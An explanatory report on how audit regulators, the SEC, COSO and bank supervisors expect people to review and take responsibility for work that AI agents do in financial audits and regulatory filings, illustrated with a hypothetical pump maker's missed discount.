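# Human oversight and accountability when AI agents do audit and regulatory reporting work

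## How audits and regulatory reports are produced, and what AI agents now do in them

In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts and gives a written opinion on whether they are fair. Investors and lenders rely on these accounts, but the company's own managers prepare them and sometimes have reasons to make the figures look better than they should. Much of an auditor's work is clerical, such as comparing invoices with contracts, chasing missing documents and writing up the results. The largest audit firms have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents, software that uses language models to carry out a task over several steps. The reports that companies and public bodies send to regulators involve the same gathering, matching and drafting, so AI agents are suited to that work too.

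### One revenue figure, from ledger to opinion

Auditors aim for reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A material misstatement is an error or omission large or important enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the report. For a hypothetical pump maker with revenue of £200 million and a pre-tax profit of £20 million, the auditor would not check all 40,000 invoices by hand. The auditor would start by setting a threshold for materiality. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, or £1 million in this case, though a smaller error can still be material if, for instance, it hides a breach of a loan agreement.

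The audit team first assesses risk by asking how revenue could be wrong and who would gain from it. Under international auditing standards, auditors presume that revenue carries a risk of fraud unless they can justify a different view, because managers under pressure can book January's sales in December or record sales that never happened. If the team also learns that the pump company negotiates discounts with its larger customers and that sales staff type in the prices by hand, revenue may also be too high because of careless mistakes, so the team designs a test for them.

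A junior auditor draws a sample of 60 invoices and asks the company for the contract, delivery note and payment record behind each one. These documents are the audit evidence. Auditors need evidence that is sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant to the question and comes from a reliable source). Neither quality makes up for a lack of the other. For example, delivery notes can show that goods left the factory, but collecting more of them would not show whether the price was right.

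Fifty-nine invoices agree with their contracts. The sixtieth omits a discount that its contract grants, so the company has overstated revenue by £9,000. That amount is trivial in itself, but the auditor uses the sample to estimate the error in the whole ledger. The error is 0.3% of the £3 million tested, and 0.3% of the ledger's £200 million is £600,000, more than half of the amount that the auditor has set as material. The team now has to find out why the error happened and will probably test more invoices. If the junior auditor had overlooked the discount clause, the estimated error would have been zero.

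The junior auditor records all this in a workpaper, which sets out the procedures performed, the evidence examined and the conclusion reached. A more senior member of the team reviews it, then usually a manager, then the partner who leads the audit. For a listed company, a reviewer from outside the team also examines the most important judgements. Each reviewer typically sees less of the underlying material than the one before. The first reviewer may reopen some of the contracts, while the partner concentrates on the conclusions and the hard judgements. If the workpaper records sixty matches and no exceptions, little in it would prompt a reviewer to recheck a particular contract.

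Professional scepticism should lead them back. This means questioning the evidence, watching for signs of error or fraud, and not assuming that evidence is sound merely because it looks orderly. When the partner is satisfied that the evidence supports a conclusion, the firm issues its opinion. The opinion may be clean, or the firm may warn readers that part of the accounts is wrong or that it could not obtain enough evidence about that part.

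### Regulatory reports and policy audit reports

In an audit, one party checks accounts that another has prepared. An organisation describes itself in a regulatory report, and how much outside checking the report gets varies a good deal.

A listed company's annual filing contains the audited accounts along with descriptions of the business, its risks and its prospects. The auditor reads that other material for conflicts with the accounts but gives no opinion on most of it. A bank's return to its supervisor is a set of fixed templates, often due every quarter, for figures such as capital, loans and cash reserves. The supervisor's software can catch a column that does not add up, but a risky loan reported in a safe category is much harder to detect because the figures still add up. Outside auditors usually give no opinion on the return as a whole, so the supervisor depends on the bank's internal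 controls and on its own power to inspect.

An AI developer's safety report describes the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, the results, and the safeguards it put in place. There is no underlying ledger to check the report against, and there are no measurement standards as settled as those in accounting. An outsider without access to the model and the test records can check little more than whether the report is consistent with itself.

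In a policy audit, the auditor checks a law, policy or organisation's document against a rubric and cites passages for each finding. A rubric for hospitals might ask whether the data policy sets a time limit for deleting patient records. The auditor answers yes, partly or no, and quotes the clause. The auditor is supposed to read the whole document rather than a sample, and no monetary threshold applies. A reviewer can quickly confirm that the quoted clause exists and supports the finding. But to check whether a later clause contradicts it, the reviewer has to read the document again, which is the work the report was meant to save.

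### Language models, agents and the people who oversee them

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a large body of text and produces new text in response to a prompt. It can summarise a contract or draft a workpaper, but it can also invent a clause or leave one out, and its prose is just as fluent when it does.

An agentic AI system is software built on one or more language models that pursues a goal over several steps with some autonomy. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, counts a system as agentic if it can work towards a goal without a person's instruction at each step (*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, 2026).

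Such a system usually needs an orchestrator, a language model that interprets the goal, divides it into tasks, and combines the results from other components. For the pump company, it might assign one agent to fetch contracts, another to compare prices, and another to draft the workpaper. An early mistake by the orchestrator affects the work of the other agents. If it reduces "test revenue" to "confirm that deliveries took place", every other agent can do its task perfectly and the discount will still go unnoticed.

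A control point is a defined moment at which a person must review an intermediate result or authorise the next step. The pump audit could have one after the system selects its sample and another before it sends a request to the client. A human in the loop is a person who directs, authorises or reviews an AI system's actions or outputs while it runs. The term covers both an auditor who opens all sixty contracts and one who approves the finished workpaper in a minute, so it does not show how much checking takes place.

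Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong answer, or to not look for a problem because the software raised no warning. The FRC lists it among the reasons a person may make a bad decision at a control point.

Blinding means keeping participants, graders or analysts from knowing a fact that could bias them. In a trial of audit software, graders could mark workpapers without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote each one, so that their opinion of the software could not affect the marks.

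### What the large firms have deployed

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC dominate the audit of large companies, and all four have announced AI agents for audit work. Most public information about these agents comes from the firms themselves, in documents that are partly advertising. These documents are better evidence of which agents a firm has made available than of how often auditors use them or how well they work.

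EY (2026) has made the broadest announcement. In April 2026 it began a global roll-out of agents inside EY Canvas, the platform on which 130,000 staff carry out 160,000 audit engagements. The firm said AI would be present in all phases of the audit immediately, but it expects the system to support all audit activities from end to end only by 2028. In August 2026 the journalist Christopher Alkan reported in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA that EY's agents could help to assign tasks, raise review notes, start requests to clients and answer questions with references to sources. Agents for gathering evidence and preparing workpapers were due later that year. In the pump audit, the agents available in August would have helped to organise the work around the sixty contracts, but a person would still have read the contracts.

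KPMG's agents are involved in more of the testing. KPMG (2025) announced that it was adding them to KPMG Clara, its audit platform for more than 95,000 auditors, including for substantive procedures, the direct tests of balances and transactions. According to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026), the firm was preparing in April 2026 to pilot orchestration agents, which choose and launch other agents, on physical assets and corporate revenue processes. In November it launched an expanded platform, KPMG Clara intelligence, in the United States. Umesh (2026), in *KPMG launches AI-enabled audit platform in the US*, described agents that sit within audit procedures, link client data to risk assessments, and are meant to automate routine tasks and first drafts of documentation. KPMG plans to use the platform in all its private company audits from 2027.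 KPMG says on its website that the agents document their reasoning at every step. This gives a reviewer more information than an answer alone, but the explanation is also machine output and needs checking.

By November 2025, PwC had a tool called Evidence Match for testing areas such as cash, fixed assets and accounts receivable, according to CFO Brew's *A look at PwC's next generation audit* (2025). A PwC leader told reporters then that an end-to-end process with AI would be in place for 2026 audits, and added, "That's our hope." By August, Alkan's account described the process as definite rather than hoped for. PwC Australia was more cautious in 2025. It was piloting its agent platform on five audit clients and aimed to reach all its audit clients by 2028. In *Experience beyond numbers*, an undated page for clients, PwC promises that its professionals make every judgement, conclusion and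 sign-off.

Less public detail is available about Deloitte. In June, Deloitte (2026) announced the launch of a unified network of agents within Omnia, its global audit platform. Alkan reported that the firm has rolled out an AI tool called Headstart across its Dutch practice and wants it to support nearly all statutory audits there.

A complete audit by agents is still an experiment. In 2026 KPMG's UK firm ran one on an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized listed companies, alongside its normal audit. The trial used more than 100 agents, according to the Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*, which relays a Financial Times report; other outlets reported dozens. A team including two partners built the agents over four months. The agents gathered and analysed data in every phase and drafted preliminary conclusions, but KPMG did not use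 their work to sign off the accounts. People set the objectives, challenged the conclusions and had to step in when an agent failed to match regulations with company records. The firm plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits, though its UK head of audit, Cath Burnet, warned that few companies have clean enough data for the agents to be used widely. PwC has run similar parallel tests.

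Ingham (2026), in *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250*, quoted Burnet as finding that the AI audit agreed with the normal one "in most cases". This is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability, because KPMG was comparing its own software with its own staff on a single client, and two audits that both miss a misstatement also agree. Burnet's claim that agents can test every transaction, where people would test a sample, is stronger. Testing every transaction would remove the guesswork of extrapolating from sixty invoices to 40,000. But the FRC points out that testing a whole population may give less conclusive evidence about each item. For example, software that compares every invoice with the company's price list will pass an invoice that omits a discount if the discount appears only in the signed contract.

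### Review, escalation and responsibility

The missed discount raises the three questions that the rules and the research have to address. One is whether a person must still review all sixty contracts, a few of them, or only the workpaper.

Another question is when an agent must escalate, or hand the decision to a person. EY's *Agentic AI*, an article on the firm's website, imagines a system that reconciles a client's transactions daily, requests evidence for anomalies and escalates "only unresolved items" to the audit team. This saves a great deal of time if the system correctly identifies what it has failed to resolve. An item it resolved wrongly would never reach the team.

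The last issue is who is accountable when an error gets through. A junior auditor who misses a clause works under a supervisor at a firm, and a partner approves the audit opinion. An agent can take over the junior's task, but it holds no licence and no regulator can fine it. Mark Babington, a director at the Financial Reporting Council, told the Financial Times that auditors remain accountable for explaining and verifying what the machines produce, the Daily Pioneer reported. It is harder to say how they could do this for the work of a hundred agents.

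## What audit regulators require people to review

Auditing standards in the UK, the US and most other countries make a named partner responsible for each audit, and that partner must review the audit's most important judgements. The audit firm mostly decides how much more a person has to check. The FRC has published the most detailed advice on how to make that decision when AI does part of the work. Its guidance of 30 March 2026 is for the central teams that build audit firms' AI tools and write the methods for using them. It describes ways to meet existing auditing standards without adding new ones.

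### The FRC's three risks

The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into three kinds: deficient output, misuse of output and non-compliant methodology.

Deficient output is output that is wrong or incomplete. A language model may invent or omit facts, distort a passage, reason badly or contradict itself. In a system with several components, small errors can grow as each component processes the previous one's work. An orchestrator that repeatedly compresses its record of the task to save space may give instructions that no longer match the original goal. People can cause deficient output too. If an auditor uploads last year's memo on the pump maker, but the company has since changed how it grants discounts, the agents may look for the wrong terms.

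Misuse happens when the output is sound but the auditor misreads it or uses it for the wrong purpose. The FRC gives the example of a tool that finds leases in a set of contracts and summarises the lease sections. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the full contracts may not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

A firm's methodology is non-compliant if it falls short of auditing standards, even when the tool works and the auditor follows instructions. Suppose a firm told its teams that comparing all 40,000 invoices with a price list could replace reading the contracts. Every team would make the same mistake, and a reviewer who checked only whether the team had followed the method would find nothing wrong.

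### Four mitigations, and how one can replace another

Most of the guidance deals with deficient output. The FRC describes four mitigations for this: system design, tool certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight.

Good system design can prevent some errors and expose others. Developers can split a long task into steps, so that the model uses more computation on each and people can check the work between them. They can have a second model critique the first model's output. They can also add ordinary software that rejects an answer if it cites no source or its figures do not add up.

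Tool certification is a firm's own testing and approval of a tool for a stated use. A tool certified to summarise minutes would need separate approval to test revenue. Firms usually cannot inspect the data an outside company used to train a model, so they have to rely more on testing the tool's output. The FRC suggests testing the tool on ordinary cases, unusual cases, a diverse range of cases, and cases that target known weaknesses. A firm may need to certify the tool again after a model update or a run of errors. The FRC sets no pass mark and expects many of the tests to be qualitative.

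A firm can influence how auditors use the tool by teaching them where it tends to fail and warning them about automation bias. Its governance rules can also restrict the tool to certain tasks or allow only prompts that specialists have written and tested.

More of one mitigation can justify less of another. The FRC says that if a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, "it may be appropriate for review activities to be less extensive". More review may be appropriate if auditors write their own prompts, because the firm's central tests are then a weaker guide to how the tool will perform.

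A firm may even accept a higher risk of deficient output if the procedure as a whole reduces the risk of a wrong audit opinion more than the alternatives would. Suppose that 200 of the pump maker's 40,000 invoices omit a discount. An auditor who checks a random sample of 60 invoices without error has about a 26% chance of finding at least one of the 200. A tool that reads every contract but misses half of the omissions would find 100, so it gives the better test despite its errors.

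This assumes that the tool's misses are scattered. If all 200 discounts are in side letters, and the tool never reads side letters, it will find none of them. An auditor who does read side letters still has a 26% chance. A firm therefore needs to know which errors its tool makes as well as how many.

### Review, oversight and the competent reviewer

The FRC uses "review" for a person's examination of the final output. "Oversight" takes place at control points while an agentic system is still running, and it can include choosing what the system does next. If the orchestrator in the pump audit left prices out of the revenue test, oversight could catch the omission before the other agents acted on the plan. A reviewer who saw only the finished workpaper would have to notice that a test of prices was missing.

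Firms choose when the control points occur. They might set one when a particular result is ready, before the system takes a certain action, or after a given amount of time. An approval at a control point is also an input to the system, so a person who approves a bad plan can cause a deficient output.

A competent reviewer can identify the errors the tool is likely to make. The FRC does not define competence by rank. Expertise in auditing and accounting may be enough for some tasks, while others call for a specialist. Knowledge of the client can also help. The reviewer should ask whether the output suits its purpose, is complete, accurate and consistent, and fits what the reviewer knows about the client. This may mean forming an independent view, for example by reading the source of a summary or listing the likely risks and comparing them with the tool's list.

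Auditors learn much of what they need to know for review by doing the work themselves. The FRC's guidance mentions the risk that firms will lose human expertise over time but treats it as out of scope. The risk still matters for review, because an auditor who has never compared contracts with invoices may not know where discounts are easy to miss.

### Why the auditor still reads the board minutes

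The FRC illustrates its approach with a hypothetical firm that builds a tool to summarise board minutes. Auditors read minutes to learn about the company and spot signs of risk, such as a customer dispute or a cash shortage. The tool first divides the minutes into numbered passages. A language model then summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year, and combines the results. The firm's prompts instruct the model to cite a passage for every statement and to include matters whose relevance is unclear.

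The hypothetical firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors and improves the prompts when it finds faults. It trains its auditors and makes them use the tested prompts. It still requires them to read the minutes as well as the summary. They must then look more closely at the cited passages wherever the summary conflicts with what they already understood about the company or affects the risk assessment. The reading requirement is the firm's own rule, and the FRC does not impose it on real firms.

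Reading the minutes is the surest protection against omissions. Suppose the pump maker's directors agreed in October to give a large customer a backdated discount, and the summary leaves this out. A reviewer who checks every citation will find them all correct. Only someone who reads the minutes, or already knows about the discount, will notice the omission.

The FRC does not treat reading as necessary in every case. In its example, the firm considers that a more complex system might produce summaries good and consistent enough for a lighter review in which nobody reads the minutes. The firm decides against this because it doubts that current models can be that consistent, and because having an auditor read the minutes is a more efficient way to gain the same confidence.

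Suppose a tool omits something important from 10% of sets of minutes, and readers catch 80% of those omissions. Then 2% of the summaries will mislead the audit team. A tool that made such omissions only 2% of the time would do just as well with no reader. But to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than 2%, the firm would first need to test about 150 sets of minutes and find no important omissions, and people would have to read all 150 sets to check.

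The hypothetical firm accepts more errors from the tool when certifying it because it knows that an auditor will read the minutes. If auditors start to skim the minutes because the tool is certified, the firm loses the check that justified certifying it. In the FRC's other example, a tool selects risky contracts for testing, and the firm does not require anyone to check the tool's classification of each contract.

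### Supervision, documentation and second review in the United States

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of US public companies, has not yet published comparable guidance on AI agents. Its general standards apply whichever tools an auditor uses.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the partner who leads an audit is responsible for it. Other team members can help supervise, but this does not reduce the partner's responsibility. The partner must review enough documentation to determine that the team carried out the audit as planned, made appropriate judgements on significant matters, and gathered enough evidence for the opinion. The partner and other supervisors decide how closely to supervise by considering the company, the task, the risk of material misstatement, and each team member's knowledge, skill and ability.

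That last factor resembles the FRC's approach, since a supervisor can check a proven auditor's work less closely than a beginner's. But the PCAOB wrote its standard for people, and the standard gives no method for rating an agent's ability. The standard also makes each team member responsible for raising concerns about significant accounting and auditing issues. An agent has no such duty, so a firm that replaces junior staff with agents has fewer people obliged to raise concerns.

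In 2024, PCAOB staff interviewed auditors, mainly from larger firms, for the *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024). The firms were using generative AI mostly for administration and research, and some did not allow it in audit procedures. They described human review as essential. Some had not changed their supervision policies, so employees were responsible for the results when they used AI tools, and supervisors were expected to be as diligent as with any other work.

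This makes it clear who is responsible but gives less guidance on how much to check. A manager who doubts a junior's workpaper can ask the junior what was in the contracts. If agents did the comparison, the employee who ran the agents may not have read the contracts. The manager might then need to check more of the evidence than usual to be as confident.

The audit file may not reveal the problem. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the file must show who performed the work, who reviewed it and when. For the pump maker, it could name the employee who ran the agents and the manager who reviewed the workpaper even if neither of them had opened a contract.

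In the US, the PCAOB's *AS 1220* also requires a second review of every audit under PCAOB standards. A firm cannot let a client use the audit report until an engagement quality reviewer has approved its release. This reviewer must be competent to lead the audit, and usually cannot have led either of the client's two previous audits. The reviewer evaluates the team's most important judgements, including those on materiality and significant risks, by talking to the team and reading documents.

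An engagement quality review is not a repeat of the audit. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets standards for US audits that the PCAOB does not cover, has a similar review. Its *SQMS 2* explains that the reviewer does not assess whether the whole engagement complies with professional standards. A second reviewer might well question why the team relied on agents to test revenue, but would be unlikely to find the missing discount.

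Even without AI agents, firms do not always carry out this mandatory human review properly. *PCAOB Report Highlights Rising Audit Deficiencies Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (O'Bannon, 2023) reports that PCAOB inspectors criticised 42% of the firms they inspected in 2022 over quality control for these reviews, up from 37% in 2020. The percentages count firms rather than audits, and they do not measure how many audit opinions were wrong. The PCAOB's own staff report, *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023), describes failings including reviewers who lacked the necessary competence and audits that had no such review at all.

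### QC 1000 and the PCAOB's work on technology

From 15 December 2026, US firms will have to follow a new standard for their internal systems, the PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control*. A firm's testing of its AI tools would form part of such a system. The board adopted the standard in May 2024 and postponed it by a year in August 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). It amended the standard in September 2026 (PCAOB, 2026), and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the amendments on 2 November.

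Two of the amendments could affect AI tools, although the PCAOB did not present them as AI measures. If a firm has several safeguards against the same risk, it can consider the others before deciding that a weakness in one is a deficiency. This is similar to the FRC's view that one mitigation can make up for another.

Under the other amendment, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit has to look for similar deficiencies in its other audits only if that deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. If an agent missed discounts throughout the pump maker's contracts, the deficiency could easily meet that condition. A firm that used the same agent for hundreds of clients might then have to re-examine many audits.

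The PCAOB has no standard specifically on AI and none on its current agenda, according to its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. Its research project on data and technology could lead to a new standard, staff guidance or more research. Its staff also plan to write guidance on how auditors use what the board calls "super intelligence" and how companies use it in their financial reporting. In 2024 the SEC approved changes that clarify auditors' duties when they use technology-assisted analysis, according to the PCAOB's *Chair Williams Statement on SEC Approval* (2024).

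In May 2026, auditors, investors, lawmakers and financial regulators urged the PCAOB to address threats to audit quality, with AI among the top concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* reports that the AICPA's standards board is considering guidance on generative and agentic AI.

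### The international standards

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that many countries adopt, including the UK, which makes some changes. ISA 220 (Revised), its standard on managing the quality of an individual audit, requires the lead partner to be involved throughout the audit and to review the documentation of significant matters and judgements. By the date of the audit report, the partner must also review documents and talk to the team to determine that there is enough evidence for the opinion. In its explanatory material, the IAASB warns auditors about automation bias.

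ISQM 1 covers quality across the whole firm, including the technology its auditors use. The UK version requires firms to have systems that provide reasonable assurance that their audits meet professional standards. The FRC connects tool certification to this duty. ISQM 2 covers the second review, by someone outside the audit team. The reviewer's work varies with the audit, and there would probably be less of it where the team made fewer significant judgements.

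ISA 500 covers audit evidence, so it directly affects how far an auditor can rely on an agent's output. The IAASB proposed a revised version in 2022, partly in response to new technology, and later combined the revision with a wider project on how auditors respond to risk. The existing ISA 500, which predates modern language models, remains in force while that work continues.

### What every regime leaves to a person

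UK, US and international standards assign the same central tasks to people in the audit of a listed company. A partner takes responsibility for the audit, reviews the significant judgements, and decides whether the evidence supports the opinion. A qualified person from outside the audit team evaluates those judgements before the firm issues its report. Agents can prepare material for these people but cannot take over their responsibilities.

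Firms use their professional judgement for most of the rest, including how many of an agent's comparisons to repeat, where to place control points, who should review each output, and how many errors a tool can make and still be certified. In the pump maker's audit, the partner has to consider whether the team has dealt with the risk of fraud in revenue, but none of the three sets of standards requires anyone to reopen all sixty contracts.

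If an audit team relies on an agent without good reason, it may lack sufficient appropriate evidence, and an inspector can criticise the audit. But the inspector would have to show that the firm's judgement was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that it broke a fixed rule.

### Fixed or proportionate review

A regulator could instead set a fixed minimum. For example, it might require a person in every audit to recheck 60 items that an agent has passed.

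One argument for a minimum is that audit firms have a conflict of interest. A firm may build a tool, judge for itself whether the tool is reliable, and then save money by reviewing less of its output. An inspector can easily find out whether someone rechecked 60 items. A minimum would also keep auditors in practice and give the firm regular data on its tool's mistakes.

Recent changes to QC 1000 give supporters of fixed rules some reason for concern. The original standard would have required larger firms to have an outsider help oversee their quality control, but the PCAOB dropped this requirement in September 2026. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Scales Back Quality Control Standard Following Audit Firm Criticism* quoted a speaker at the board meeting who did not think the board had made "an obvious case for rescission", especially for firms that audit more than 500 public companies. The board's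 chairman acknowledged in the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* that investor groups had already warned the board not to use a delay as a pretext for broader changes.

In the same statement, the chairman also said that firms had told the board that some requirements cost more than expected without improving audits enough to justify the expense, and that others were needlessly prescriptive. Advocates of proportionate review can similarly argue that a fixed minimum for reviewing AI work takes up time on low-risk work that auditors could spend on harder questions, and that it may become a formality. The PCAOB's inspection findings on engagement quality reviews suggest that requiring a review does not ensure that it is done well.

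A minimum of 60 would also protect against some failures much better than others. If a tool wrongly passed 5% of items, a person who rechecked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Errors are harder to find in the earlier example, where the tool found 100 of the 200 missing discounts and left the other 100 among the roughly 39,900 invoices it passed. Rechecking 60 of those invoices would give the auditor only about a 14% chance of finding a missing discount. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to recheck about 1,200.

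A small fixed minimum of checking is therefore a reasonable safeguard against a badly broken tool, but it could give false comfort about one that is only moderately flawed. It would work best with more checking added where the risk is higher. The PCAOB's supervision standard already does this by requiring the partner's own review and letting the rest of the supervision vary with risk.

Proportionate review depends on good evidence about how often a tool fails and in what way. The FRC leaves each firm to gather that evidence and decide what is good enough. In both of the FRC's examples, the firm keeps most of the documentation about the tool centrally, so investors could not tell whether a lighter review was justified.

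## What people must attest in regulatory reports

Whoever files a regulatory report usually has to attest to it, whether or not an outside auditor checks it. An attestation is a named person's formal statement that a report is accurate or that controls work. Most laws that require one predate language models. They specify who must sign and what the signature means, but give much less detail on how the signer should check the report.

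### What the chief executive and finance chief certify

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, *Public Law 107–204* (2002). Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report. They must also state that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, it omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading, and its financial statements fairly present the company's financial condition and results.

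The rest of the certificate covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch errors. The officers accept responsibility for these controls and state that they designed the controls to bring material information to their attention. They must evaluate the controls and report their conclusions and any significant changes. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses, and about any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

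Section 906 requires the officers to sign a second certificate stating that the report fully complies with the securities law and fairly presents the company's condition and results. An officer who signs knowing that this is untrue faces a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. For a wilful false certificate, the maximum is $5 million and twenty years.

Both sections depend heavily on what the officers know. Suppose the pump maker were a US public company, and an AI agent missed £2 million of discounts when it prepared the revenue figure. The report would contain a material misstatement, but officers who didn't know about the discounts could still have been truthful about what they knew. Their statements about controls would be harder to defend. If nobody had tested whether the agent read side letters, the officers would have had little reason to think information about discounts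 would reach them.

### What section 404 adds about controls

Under section 404, a company's annual report must include management's assessment of whether its controls over financial reporting are effective. The outside auditor must also attest to the controls, though Congress later exempted smaller companies from this requirement. The UK Corporate Governance Code is less strict: boards are expected to declare each year whether their material controls are effective, or explain why they have not done so.

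Most US public companies assess their controls against a framework from COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the framework to language models. It advises companies to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence and to match the amount of human checking to the risk.

COSO asks whether management relies on the AI, meaning it depends on the output as part of its evidence that a control works. Suppose a tool matches journal entries, the individual records in a ledger, to supporting documents. A manager who approves the entries after seeing only the tool's output is relying on it. When management relies on the AI, the company should document the prompt, settings and model version, justify any sampling, record how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support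 the control.

If a person repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the review, COSO treats this as non-reliance on the tool and may expect less evidence. This is reasonable when the person repeats every match. But if someone rechecks only 50 of 5,000 matches, the company still relies on the tool for the other 4,950. If the company keeps fewer records about the tool because of the sample check, it may be unable to investigate an error in the unchecked matches.

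One of COSO's examples resembles the pump maker's problem. A company uses AI to extract suppliers' discount terms from contracts. One supplier's new contract template uses unfamiliar wording, which the tool misreads as "no discount". The company responds by flagging new templates automatically and checking the tool's accuracy across all active suppliers every quarter. Managers can test whether both checks happen, so they have something specific to assess under section 404.

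In June 2026 FEI (2026), an association of finance executives that also sponsors COSO, released its own framework for AI in financial reporting controls.

### What the SEC expects when AI prepares the figures

The SEC has so far preferred general principles to detailed rules on AI in financial reporting. In *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*, Ho reported on a June 2026 speech by Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the agency. Dusza thought the technology was changing too quickly for prescriptive guidance and expected the staff to issue reminders and questions instead.

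Some of Dusza's questions were about suppliers. A company may not know that its outside payroll or accounting service now contains AI, or what assurance the supplier can give about it. Dusza also asked how companies control the large amounts of data that AI tools use, and how often they update their risk assessments. In the past, only a small group of people could change the systems behind a company's accounts. Employers now encourage staff at all levels to experiment with AI, so the finance chief may not know about every tool that affects the figures.

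The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, issued a statement on 3 December 2026, subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold" according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 reported in *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026) that Hohl stressed that management remains responsible for accurate financial statements and effective controls, and cannot transfer this responsibility to technology suppliers. A supplier's test results can support management's assessment, but management must decide whether they are good enough for its own accounts.

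Managers need some expertise to make that decision. According to EY (2025), SEC staff said at a December 2025 conference that companies need a governance structure with the right expertise to set AI policies.

### Checking an AI-drafted filing before signing it

Some companies already draft their filings with AI. The law firm KJK (2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the chipmaker ON Semiconductor drafts large parts of its financial reports this way. Hewlett Packard Enterprise was piloting a system that writes first drafts of the financial statements in its SEC filings. A PCAOB board member said in a late 2025 speech, *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, that companies were also using AI to gather information for journal entries.

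A certificate covers a whole report, so an AI system needs to be much more accurate than one might expect. Suppose a filing contains 400 figures and factual statements, and the system gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the filing will contain four errors on average and has only about a 2% chance of containing none. If human reviewers catch 90% of the errors, the chance of an error-free filing rises to 67%. Most of the remaining errors would be too small to make the certificate false, but the reviewers cannot assume that they will miss only small ones.

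The wording of the certificate that officers sign under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act implies parts of a checking procedure, though the Act does not set one out. The officers state that they have reviewed the report, which an officer who read only an AI summary of an AI draft could hardly say honestly. Officers would also need good reason to believe the figures. Ordinary software can trace most figures back to the ledger, and people can investigate those that do not match.

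Explanations need a different check. If the draft attributes a rise in revenue to stronger demand, someone in sales should check that claim against the order data. A fluent but false explanation may convince the finance chief for the same reason it would convince an investor.

To catch omissions, the company can ask the heads of sales, legal and operations to list the quarter's important events before they see the draft. Someone can then compare the lists with the filing. In the pump maker's case, the sales director might list a backdated discount that no agent had found.

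Many companies also ask divisional managers to sign internal certificates, which the chief executive and finance chief rely on when they sign their own. These certificates are useful if the managers know the business behind the figures. A certificate from a manager who merely approved an agent's output adds little to what the finance chief already knows. Companies that use agents could ask managers to state what they checked themselves and what they accepted from the agent.

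The officers should also consider whether using the agent has changed the controls. If an agent replaces the staff who reconcile the accounts, that could be a significant change that the officers have to report.

### What banks attest in supervisory returns

US banks file a quarterly return called the Call Report. The chief financial officer attests that the report follows the official instructions and is true and correct to the best of the officer's knowledge and belief. At least three directors must also sign at a national bank, and at least two at a state bank that is not a member of the Federal Reserve System. The directors declare that they have examined the report and that it is correct to the best of their knowledge and belief.

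Directors can examine a return without seeing the records behind it. Suppose an agent categorizes loans by reading their files, and it records a $40 million construction loan as a mortgage on a finished building. Total lending is still correct, but the bank appears less exposed to construction than it is. Directors might notice if construction lending fell sharply in one quarter. If the agent had made the same mistake every quarter, they would probably need someone to compare a sample of loan files with the categories the agent assigned.

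Federal law gives national banks an incentive to test the agents that prepare their reports. The penalties for a false report are lowest if the error was inadvertent and the bank had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. They are higher for a bank without such procedures, and highest for one that files a false report knowingly or with reckless disregard for its accuracy. A bank that never tested its agent could have difficulty showing that it qualified for the lowest penalties.

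The main international data rules are the *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), issued by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators. They apply to the largest banks. A bank should be able to produce accurate and complete risk data, largely by automated means. It should also reconcile the data with other sources, including its accounts, and document how it processes the data. The principles mainly concern internal risk reports, but the European Central Bank expects the banks it supervises to apply them to supervisory returns too. For the misclassified construction loan, good documentation would let a reviewer trace the figure back to the loan file and see that an agent had chosen the category.

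Under the UK's rules for senior managers, each large bank must make one named executive responsible for the integrity of its regulatory reporting.

### US model risk guidance leaves out AI agents

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on how banks should test and control these models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the regulators consider "novel and rapidly evolving".

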